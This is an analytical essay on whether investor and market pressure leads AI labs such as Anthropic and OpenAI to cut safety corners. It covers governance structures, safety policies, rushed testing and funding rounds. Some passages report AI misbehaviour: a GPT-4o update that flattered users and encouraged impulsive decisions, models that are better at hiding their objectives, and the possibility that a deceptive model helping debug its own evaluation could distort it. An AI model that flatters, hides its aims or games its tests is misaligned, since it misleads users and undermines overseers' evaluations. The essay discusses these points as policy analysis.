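Injuries fell after buyouts, even though buyouts increase debt. They fell less where the buyout involved more debt, in line with Cohn and Wardlaw's results, but something else outweighed that effect. One possible explanation is that the companies no longer faced pressure from the stock market. The improvement was greater at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded frequently. Buyouts of companies that were already unlisted brought no clear change, though that sample was small. One former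 private equity executive said his firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years after a buyout, which he said listed companies can't do. But the new owners also monitored operations more closely, which could have reduced injuries by itself. Cohn and colleagues call their conclusions about short-term pressure speculative.

Coal mines that moved in the opposite direction provide the closest comparison with severe AI accidents. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) used data on 4,257 US mines to follow individual mines as they passed between unlisted and listed owners, which kept the geology and most of the equipment the same. Under listed ownership, inspectors found 57% more violations they thought unlikely to cause an accident, but no significant increase in violations highly likely to cause one. Deaths rose by 0.097 per mine per year, more than four times the sample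 average of 0.022.

Output per hour rose by 13%. The extra violations were concentrated in the mines with the largest productivity gains and appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry think managers feel most pressure then, because outside shareholders can't tell bad luck from bad management. The managers apparently accepted more of the risks that would probably never materialise while they were in charge. A lab that skips a test for a rare catastrophe would be taking the same kind of risk.

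Some research instead links a stock market listing to better workplace safety. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable unlisted ones. The gap was about 8% before any adjustment. They attribute it to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at unlisted ones. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* likewise found fewer injuries at companies with more analyst coverage.

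These findings are compatible if a listing brings both more pressure and more scrutiny. Scrutiny works best against harm that outsiders can see, such as a high injury count, and less well against a neglected precaution that hasn't yet caused an accident. The coal data fit this explanation, because when the mine regulator moved its offices further from some mines, violations rose at those owned by listed companies but not at the others. Christensen and colleagues, cited by Gilje and Wittry, found that mines became safer, and less productive, after a law required listed owners to include safety records in their financial reports. If AI follows the same pattern, Anthropic's listing might improve its published documents while increasing the temptation to save time on tests that outsiders can't check.

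### Can these results be applied to AI?

Researchers can measure the effects of money on injuries because injuries are common. The workplaces Cohn and Wardlaw studied had about four a year for every hundred employees. Rose had 30 years of data, but the airlines she studied averaged only one fatal accident every six years, so she relied mainly on non-fatal ones. If two groups of companies had equal opportunities for accidents and one group was 10% more dangerous, a rough calculation suggests that each group would need about 800 accidents before the difference stood out clearly from chance. Nobody will or should wait for that many severe AI accidents, so a comparison of AI developers has to look at precautions instead, much as Gilje and Wittry counted violations as well as deaths.

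Workplace injuries and AI accidents also differ in who bears the losses. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated, with many assumptions, that each injury costs the employer about $99,000 through higher wages, lost working time and other effects. Companies neglected safety even though they paid for part of the harm. An AI accident might mostly harm strangers, which would give a developer less reason to prevent it.

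Regulation differs even more. US law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, while AI developers mostly evaluate their own models. If inspections limit the worst corner-cutting, as the coal data suggest, financial pressure could have a larger effect on AI developers than on mines or airlines.

Most of the measured effects are modest, however, at around 5–15%. Rose found that airlines in Alaska had about three and a half times as many accidents as comparable airlines elsewhere, a far larger difference than any she could link to profits. Differences in leadership or in who is ahead in the race could just as easily hide the effect of funding among eight AI developers.

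## Can mission-driven independent labs afford to put safety first?

In other industries, money explains only a modest part of the difference between safe and dangerous companies. Defenders of independent AI labs believe leadership and rules explain more. They argue that a division of Google or Meta must serve its parent's business, while an independent company can choose its own purpose and look for investors who accept it. Anthropic is the usual example. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

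The argument has four premises:

1. People who care about safety control the company.
2. Its legal form protects them when caution costs money.
3. Customers and staff reward caution, which makes it cheaper.
4. Rivals copy good practice, so one careful lab makes the others safer too.

A mission statement alone is weak evidence that a lab will put safety first, because nearly every lab has one. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes much the same promise to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An independent lab differs from other labs only if someone there can enforce the promise.

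### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's seven founders together own only about a tenth of the company, judging by the share counts in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic created five classes of share to keep control with the founders and the trust.

| Who holds the shares | What they can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
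| Founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of general votes; three of seven directors | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Four of seven directors | No say in daily management or strategy |
| The public (Class A) | 49.9% of general votes | Can't outvote the founders while most of them agree |
| Employees (Class E) | A few specified matters | No vote on anything else |
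| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | Almost nothing | Shares gain votes only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The trust exists partly to guard against the founders changing their minds about safety or misjudging a danger, but it can't stop a launch directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. It is also unclear whether managers must ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to do so.

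Suppose the trustees wanted to hold a powerful model back for two months and the founders wanted to release it. The dispute could go like this:

1. The trustees ask the four directors they elect to vote for a delay, and try to replace any who refuse.
2. For one of those four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice, or its decision to remove the director without alleging misconduct. The employees then decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.
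3. If the employees side with the founders, the trust can count on only three of the seven directors. The founders elect another three, and the disputed seat decides the matter.
4. If the trust prevails anyway, all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can dissolve it.

The trust's majority on the board therefore depends on a seat that the founders and employees can contest. In late October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita had warned about this alliance of founders and employees. He argued after OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis that even inventive governance struggles to restrain the profit motive.

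Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is now much better protected against outside investors, because dissolving it has required every founder's consent since the listing. In June 2026, a large enough majority of those investors could still end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had criticized the trust because shareholders could apparently overrule the trustees and Anthropic hadn't published the details. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust, defended the shareholders' power in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

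At the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not bend to business pressure. Shareholders can't dismiss him for keeping that promise as long as most founders support him. But if the founders want to hurry, the trust is a weak check on them. The trust would gain power once the founders' special share lapsed, which would happen when enough of them had left.

Anthropic's founders may have less personal financial incentive to cut safety corners than their fortunes suggest, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. If a fall in the share price cost a founder $1 billion on paper, only about $200 million would come from wealth they plan to keep. The rest would come from money meant for causes they want to support, and they may care about those causes just as much.

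### What does the legal form protect?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must weigh that purpose, shareholders' returns, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the advantage of this structure with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests too. By the same logic, Anthropic's directors can delay a profitable model without breaking the law.

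However, while this legal form protects directors who delay a release for more tests, it doesn't require them to delay. They must balance three interests, but they decide how much each one counts, and Anthropic largely decides how to measure its benefit to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a model might endanger have no such right.

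A legal commitment to public benefit is worth more than a slogan. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

Much then depends on the individuals involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were a global health leader, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. None of them is an AI safety researcher. But Narasimhan's industry must satisfy regulators before selling a new product, which could be good preparation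 for judging whether a model needs more tests.

### Do customers and staff reward caution?

Businesses that build on a model have reason to pay for a reliable one, and Anthropic has shown that a company can keep warning about the dangers of AI and still grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion by mid-2026, up from $10 billion the year before, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*.

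But these customers may value capability more than caution. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to a period when Claude did less well against its rivals in practical use. SAN also warned that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Customers gain little from tests that mainly protect other people, so their demand for safety is a much stronger reason to spend on reliability than to delay a launch because of extreme risks.

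Employees may care more about extreme risks. Many of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and a lab that disappoints such people could lose researchers who are hard to replace. Employees can also embarrass the lab. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that the company was behaving recklessly, and on the day of the listing he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

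OpenAI is the best counterexample. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode shows that employees can defeat a board with full legal authority over the company. It doesn't show that staff rejected caution, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Staff also had a financial reason to oppose the board, since many were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

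Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If newer employees care more about their shares than the early staff did, their vote on the trust's disputed seat could make Anthropic less careful.

### Do rivals copy a careful lab?

Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which it tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially so that others compete to be careful too. The history of safety frameworks supports this idea. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own framework in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR had proposed the idea of such policies, but Anthropic's adoption made it look practical because Anthropic was selling models.

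However, rivals can copy the document without the hard commitments, as xAI did when it listed measures it "may" use. Critics also object that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have any influence, and that its progress makes everyone else hurry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company thinks it needs to do to keep up with rivals.

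Anthropic answers that less careful companies would continue without it. That may be true, but every developer can say the same about its competitors, and OpenAI's founders said something similar about Google in 2015. The claim is more convincing when a lab accepts a disadvantage that its rivals avoid, and Anthropic had two chances to do so in early 2026.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's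 actions retaliatory. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract was worth at most $200 million, but the designation put far more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the military might also stop buying Claude. Anthropic still warns investors that the dispute could cause it significant harm, however the courts rule. Its managers therefore knowingly risked a large loss to keep a promise about how customers could use Claude.

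Anthropic's business didn't collapse as feared. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The refusal was still meaningful, because nobody could have known the outcome at the time. The outcome may even support the view that principled behaviour can attract customers, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days of the ban.

There are reasonable objections to the refusal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Even for people who dislike the Pentagon's terms, it is a serious question whether a private company or an elected government should decide how the armed forces use AI. The refusal also did little to start a race to the top on safety. Within hours OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. The agreement accepted all lawful uses but, according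 to OpenAI, still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The episode is also limited evidence about whether labs cut corners on safety for a more basic reason. Anthropic turned down a customer's terms, but it didn't have to postpone a model, so the refusal didn't set it back against its rivals in developing AI.

### Holding back Mythos

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic did postpone a release. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but considered the model too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

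For about two months, Anthropic gave up most of its best model's potential sales. Sceptics suspected that it did so for publicity or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much better the model was at finding them. The danger was therefore not just marketing, though a shortage of computing power could still have reduced the sales Anthropic lost by waiting.

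Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Its managers chose to wait anyway, which is good evidence that they care about the risk. But because no rule required them to wait, the next decision also depends on their judgement.

### Weakening the promise to pause

Anthropic had removed its strictest rule shortly before. The 2023 version of the policy had a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities got ahead of the necessary safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this rule to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens. It cites a longtime critic who says employees used the same image when they assured him, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company.

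Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to stop whenever its safeguards fell short, but said it would delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of some of those reports.

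Anthropic gave several reasons:

- If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.
- The science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds that the company had hoped for in 2023. Many results fell into a grey area where a model might or might not be dangerous.
- Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile government, were probably beyond any single company.

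A strict rule can also distort the tests. If a bad result would halt the company, the people who interpret the results are under pressure to find that the model is just below the limit. Regular reports with outside reviewers might give a more accurate picture than a threshold that nobody is willing to report crossing.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed some of the new transparency but saw the change as a sign that safety methods were falling behind the models. He worried that without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The condition about leading the race is another problem, because Anthropic itself judges whether it leads. A company that trails slightly can keep going, and so can its equally cautious rival.

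Anthropic weakened its promise, even if its reasons were sincere and perhaps right. The signs are the same ones that suggested OpenAI had weakened its promise on persuasion. The revision came late, after Anthropic had said that same month that it was becoming difficult to rule out the next danger level in AI research for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic justified the revision mainly by pointing to its competitors. The reports and reviews are new obligations that replace part of what it removed, but they inform the public about a danger without requiring the company to stop.

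Pressure from rivals explains the change better than a shortage of cash does, since Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier the same month. The change also shows the limits of the company's governance, because the policy required the board to approve any revision after consulting the trust, and neither body prevented this one.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says it may become less able to measure how well its models' aims match its own, partly because the models have become better at hiding their objectives. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a promise to act. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not on its own slow the development of the most advanced models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with bold stands that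 required some sacrifice, but judges its safety culture still inadequate.

### OpenAI's longer record

OpenAI made the mission argument first. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it could develop AI without having to make money for investors. In 2019 it delayed the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse. That deserves the same credit as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, even though GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. Also in 2019, OpenAI created a subsidiary that could offer investors a limited return, because donations couldn't pay for the computing power it wanted.

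In July 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, over four years. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it the promised share.

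That was cutting a safety corner by the definition used for every company here, because resources that OpenAI had publicly set aside for safety went elsewhere. OpenAI said it had spread the work across its research teams, which can be a sensible way to organise it but doesn't explain the missing computing power. The episode is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its safety staff in late 2026.

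In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and control of the board. An agreement with California's attorney general gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the new structure protected the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

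On paper, the committee has more direct power to stop a launch than Anthropic's trust does, though the academic paper that Fortune discussed favored Anthropic's structure. Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough, but the committee can overrule that decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the business. But many of his fellow directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A critic quoted in the Fortune article said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement should it hinder a stock market listing.

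OpenAI's restructuring left its mission with more formal protections than many critics had expected, but the company accepted them only after months of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If pressure from those officials secured the protections, it did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than the nonprofit's own rules did.

### A lab with nothing to sell

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever tried to remove commercial pressure altogether. He founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. Such a lab has no customers to lose if it delays a release, and its investors know from the start that they may wait years for any revenue.

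By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. That is a lot for a company without a product, but only a fortieth of what OpenAI raised in its record round. If progress requires enormous computing power, the company will have to ask investors for much more, and a demonstration of its technology would help persuade them. It is also exposed to richer rivals. Meta tried to buy it in 2025 and, when that failed, hired Gross.

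Sutskever has become less certain about the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the company might release its technology gradually after all. He argued that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI and will prepare for it better if they can see it. He didn't attribute his change in thinking to money.

His argument weakens the idea that a lab is safest when it sells nothing. Releasing limited models early lets outsiders find faults while the stakes are fairly low, and it gives rivals something to copy. Safe Superintelligence is not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared, and it has not released a model, so it has had no occasion to publish a system card. Having no customers may make it very careful, but outsiders have almost no evidence to check whether it is.

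## Do fundraising and valuations push independent labs to release early?

Investors who put tens of billions of dollars into a lab usually expect it to grow fast. Critics of independent labs argue that this expectation leads the labs to launch models before testing them properly. Safe Superintelligence, however, found investors willing to wait years for a product.

### How one funding round leads to the next

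The argument has four steps, and Anthropic's accounts for 2026 illustrate each of them:

1. Investors pay for growth that hasn't happened yet. In late May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualised revenue.
2. The lab shows growth by launching better models and selling more. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.
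3. The lab spends heavily on computing power for its next models. In the first half of the year Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and only $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.
4. The lab signs contracts for still more computing power, which it can pay for only if sales keep rising. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic told investors in its prospectus.

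The price of a funding round determines how much of the lab its existing owners give up for the money raised. Anthropic's May round raised $65 billion at a valuation that included the new money, so the new investors received about 6.7% of the company. At a valuation 10% lower, they would have received about 7.5%, which would have cost the earlier owners roughly $6.5 billion. In the rule for when a lab should wait, this loss is F, the penalty from investors. Managers who believe a strong launch could move the price that much have good reason to launch before they settle it.

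None of these steps requires an unsafe launch, and a model that misbehaves in public could also lower the price. As in Stein's model, the argument holds only if investors can't see the sacrifice, which here means that they notice a late model more readily than a skipped test.

### Conditions attached to the money

Investors can also write their demands into the contract. On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. It promised the first $10 billion for April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had changed its rules for dividing profits among investors by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion.

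OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion, half the round, if it missed the deadline. It completed its restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, TechInformed reported.

This condition put pressure on OpenAI's governance rather than on its tests. OpenAI did not need to launch anything to meet it, and launching early would not have helped. But the condition still shows how much influence an investor can gain by paying in instalments, because it targeted a structure set up to limit investors' earnings.

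Instalments don't always have this effect. In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three instalments, subject only to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026), so OpenAI didn't have to impress SoftBank again before each payment. SoftBank had paid two instalments by 1 July and planned to pay the last on 1 October (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

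Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI, which OpenAI would receive if it went public or reached a technological milestone, comes closer to rewarding a launch. So does an agreement that lets Google make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. A revenue target is probably the condition most likely to hurry a launch, because releasing a better model is one of the quickest ways for a lab to sell more.

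### Less time for tests at OpenAI

The best-documented cases of rushed testing come from OpenAI. The first is GPT-4o, which launched on 13 May 2024 and was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three people familiar with the launch told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet it (July 2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal). OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers finished in one week despite complaints from employees.

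A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account. The team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had decided not to work that way again. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. The company had also held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work.

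OpenAI cut a corner, though a fairly small one. It shortened a step it had just promised to take seriously, and its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results for the company's leaders, had little time to analyse them. OpenAI published the system card in August, three months after the launch. But the fallback plan was a real precaution, and many of the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

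OpenAI does not seem to have kept its promise of more time. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testing time had fallen from months to days. The paper spoke to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 underwent six months of testing before its release in 2023, but some testers had less than a week for o3, a more capable model launched on 16 April 2025. One of them called this "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

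The length of a test is a crude measure of its quality. Software that runs thousands of questions overnight can shorten testing by weeks without making a model more dangerous. OpenAI said it had automated much of its testing, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

But automation doesn't address two other criticisms. First, OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to test how much they could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, weaker models. OpenAI said that no standard required such training and that it documented its methods openly. Second, METR, one of the outside testers, reported that it had examined o3 in a "relatively short time" and with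 only simple software for letting the model use tools. It expected that more effort would have brought out stronger performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A test that underestimates a model may place it below a danger threshold it has crossed.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI for the rush. Nobody in the published accounts of either episode says that OpenAI shortened the tests to please investors. But pressure from rivals is hard to separate from pressure from investors, since a lab that falls behind will raise its next round on worse terms.

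### Pleasing users and selling advertisements

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. ChatGPT praised poor ideas, agreed with users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreement, and this weakened other parts of the training that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch. It released the update because the users' reactions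 were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised that testers' concerns about behaviour could block future launches even if the test results were good.

The link to fundraising is indirect. SoftBank had already signed its agreement, so no investor was waiting for this update. But user growth is part of what investors pay for, and OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of what users liked than to its testers' doubts about the model. OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing the update quickly and publishing a detailed explanation. Without the explanation, outsiders might never have learned about those doubts.

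Advertising could strengthen the same temptation. In 2024 Altman described advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT, and in February it began testing them in the United States on its free service and cheapest subscription. OpenAI argues that advertising helps it offer the service to people who can't pay. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not try to maximise the time people spend in the app.

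Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that month, wrote in the New York Times that the first advertisements would probably follow these principles. She feared that later ones would not, because the company would earn more by breaking its own rules. Selling advertisements skips no safety test, but it gives OpenAI a financial reason to make a chatbot that people enjoy using for longer, and the April 2025 update showed how easily a model that people enjoy can start giving bad advice.

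### Do launches come just before funding rounds?

If labs rush models out to impress investors, launches should tend to come shortly before funding rounds, especially rushed launches. The table lists seven rounds with notable launches before and after them, but omits many smaller updates.

| Lab | Funding round | Notable launch before | Notable launch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 October 2024: $6.6bn | o1-preview, 20 days earlier | o1, 64 days later |
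| OpenAI | 31 March 2025: up to $40bn agreed | GPT-4.5, 32 days earlier | o3, 16 days later |
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026: $110bn agreed | GPT-5.3-Codex, 22 days earlier | GPT-5.4, 6 days later |
| Anthropic | 3 March 2025: $3.5bn | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7 days earlier | Claude 4, 80 days later |
| Anthropic | 2 September 2025: $13bn | Claude Opus 4.1, 28 days earlier | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27 days later |
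| Anthropic | 12 February 2026: $30bn | Claude Opus 4.6, 7 days earlier | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 days later |
| Anthropic | Late May 2026: $65bn | Claude Mythos Preview, about 7 weeks earlier, restricted | Claude Fable 5, about 2 weeks later |

In six of the seven cases, the lab launched a model in the five weeks before the round. This may only reflect how often these labs launch models. If a lab launches something notable every six weeks, a round on a randomly chosen date has about a five in six chance of coming within five weeks after a launch, so chance alone would produce about six such cases out of seven.

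Two of the seven rounds, both at Anthropic, followed a launch by only seven days. That is more striking, but under the same assumption, at least two of seven rounds would follow a launch that closely about one time in three. Even a clear pattern would not prove that fundraising speeds up releases, because a lab can wait to raise money until it has a good model to show.

The rushed tests fit the fundraising theory less well than the launches do. GPT-4o came out 142 days before OpenAI's next round closed, and o3 came out 16 days after SoftBank had signed. If the wish to close a round had caused the rush, o3's testing should have been getting less rushed by then. Talks with investors start months before an announcement, so fundraising may still have had some influence, but the dates favour the testers' own explanation, which was competition.

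Claude Opus 4.6 is a better candidate for a release hurried by fundraising. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that its staff had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it, partly because they were short of time. A flawed or deceptive model could in principle distort its own evaluation this way. Anthropic announced its $30 billion round a week after the launch, so fundraising may have contributed to the time pressure. But competition could explain it just as well, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a direct competitor, on the same day as Opus 4.6.

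Anthropic's May 2026 funding round is the strongest evidence against the theory. The company more than doubled its valuation while withholding its best model from most customers, and it launched Claude Fable 5 only after the investors had paid. An announcement, a few selected users and rapidly growing sales of older models were evidently enough to impress investors without a general release. A lab with a dramatic result to announce may be better able to delay a release before a round than a lab without one.

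### OpenAI puts off its listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Altman told Fortune in an interview on 11 September that the company would not list that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said he wanted to work on safety and on cooperation between companies and governments, and was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

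The decision is evidence that OpenAI was not desperate for money. The company gave up, at least for a while, a chance to raise a very large sum at a possible valuation of $1 trillion, and closed off for the rest of the year one of the two routes to Amazon's $35 billion. Its business was doing well enough to allow this. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue had grown by 20% between June and July alone.

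Safety was probably not the only reason. In June, before the summer's hacking incidents, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a listing in 2027. According to Ma, a major consideration at the time was SpaceX's listing, after which its shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. War with Iran had also unsettled the markets. A company that expects a poor price has a good commercial reason to wait, but it looks better if it cites safety.

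Altman's explanation for keeping OpenAI private also supports part of the case against investors. He told Fortune that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", which implies that he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late August OpenAI was still holding back its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. By 10 September, the day before the interview, Astra was powering a new version of ChatGPT for banks. OpenAI was willing to wait some weeks to release a model and at least several months to sell shares. The model delay is better evidence of how OpenAI treats safety, because a listing doesn't expose anyone to an untested model.

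### Plenty of cash, and far larger bills

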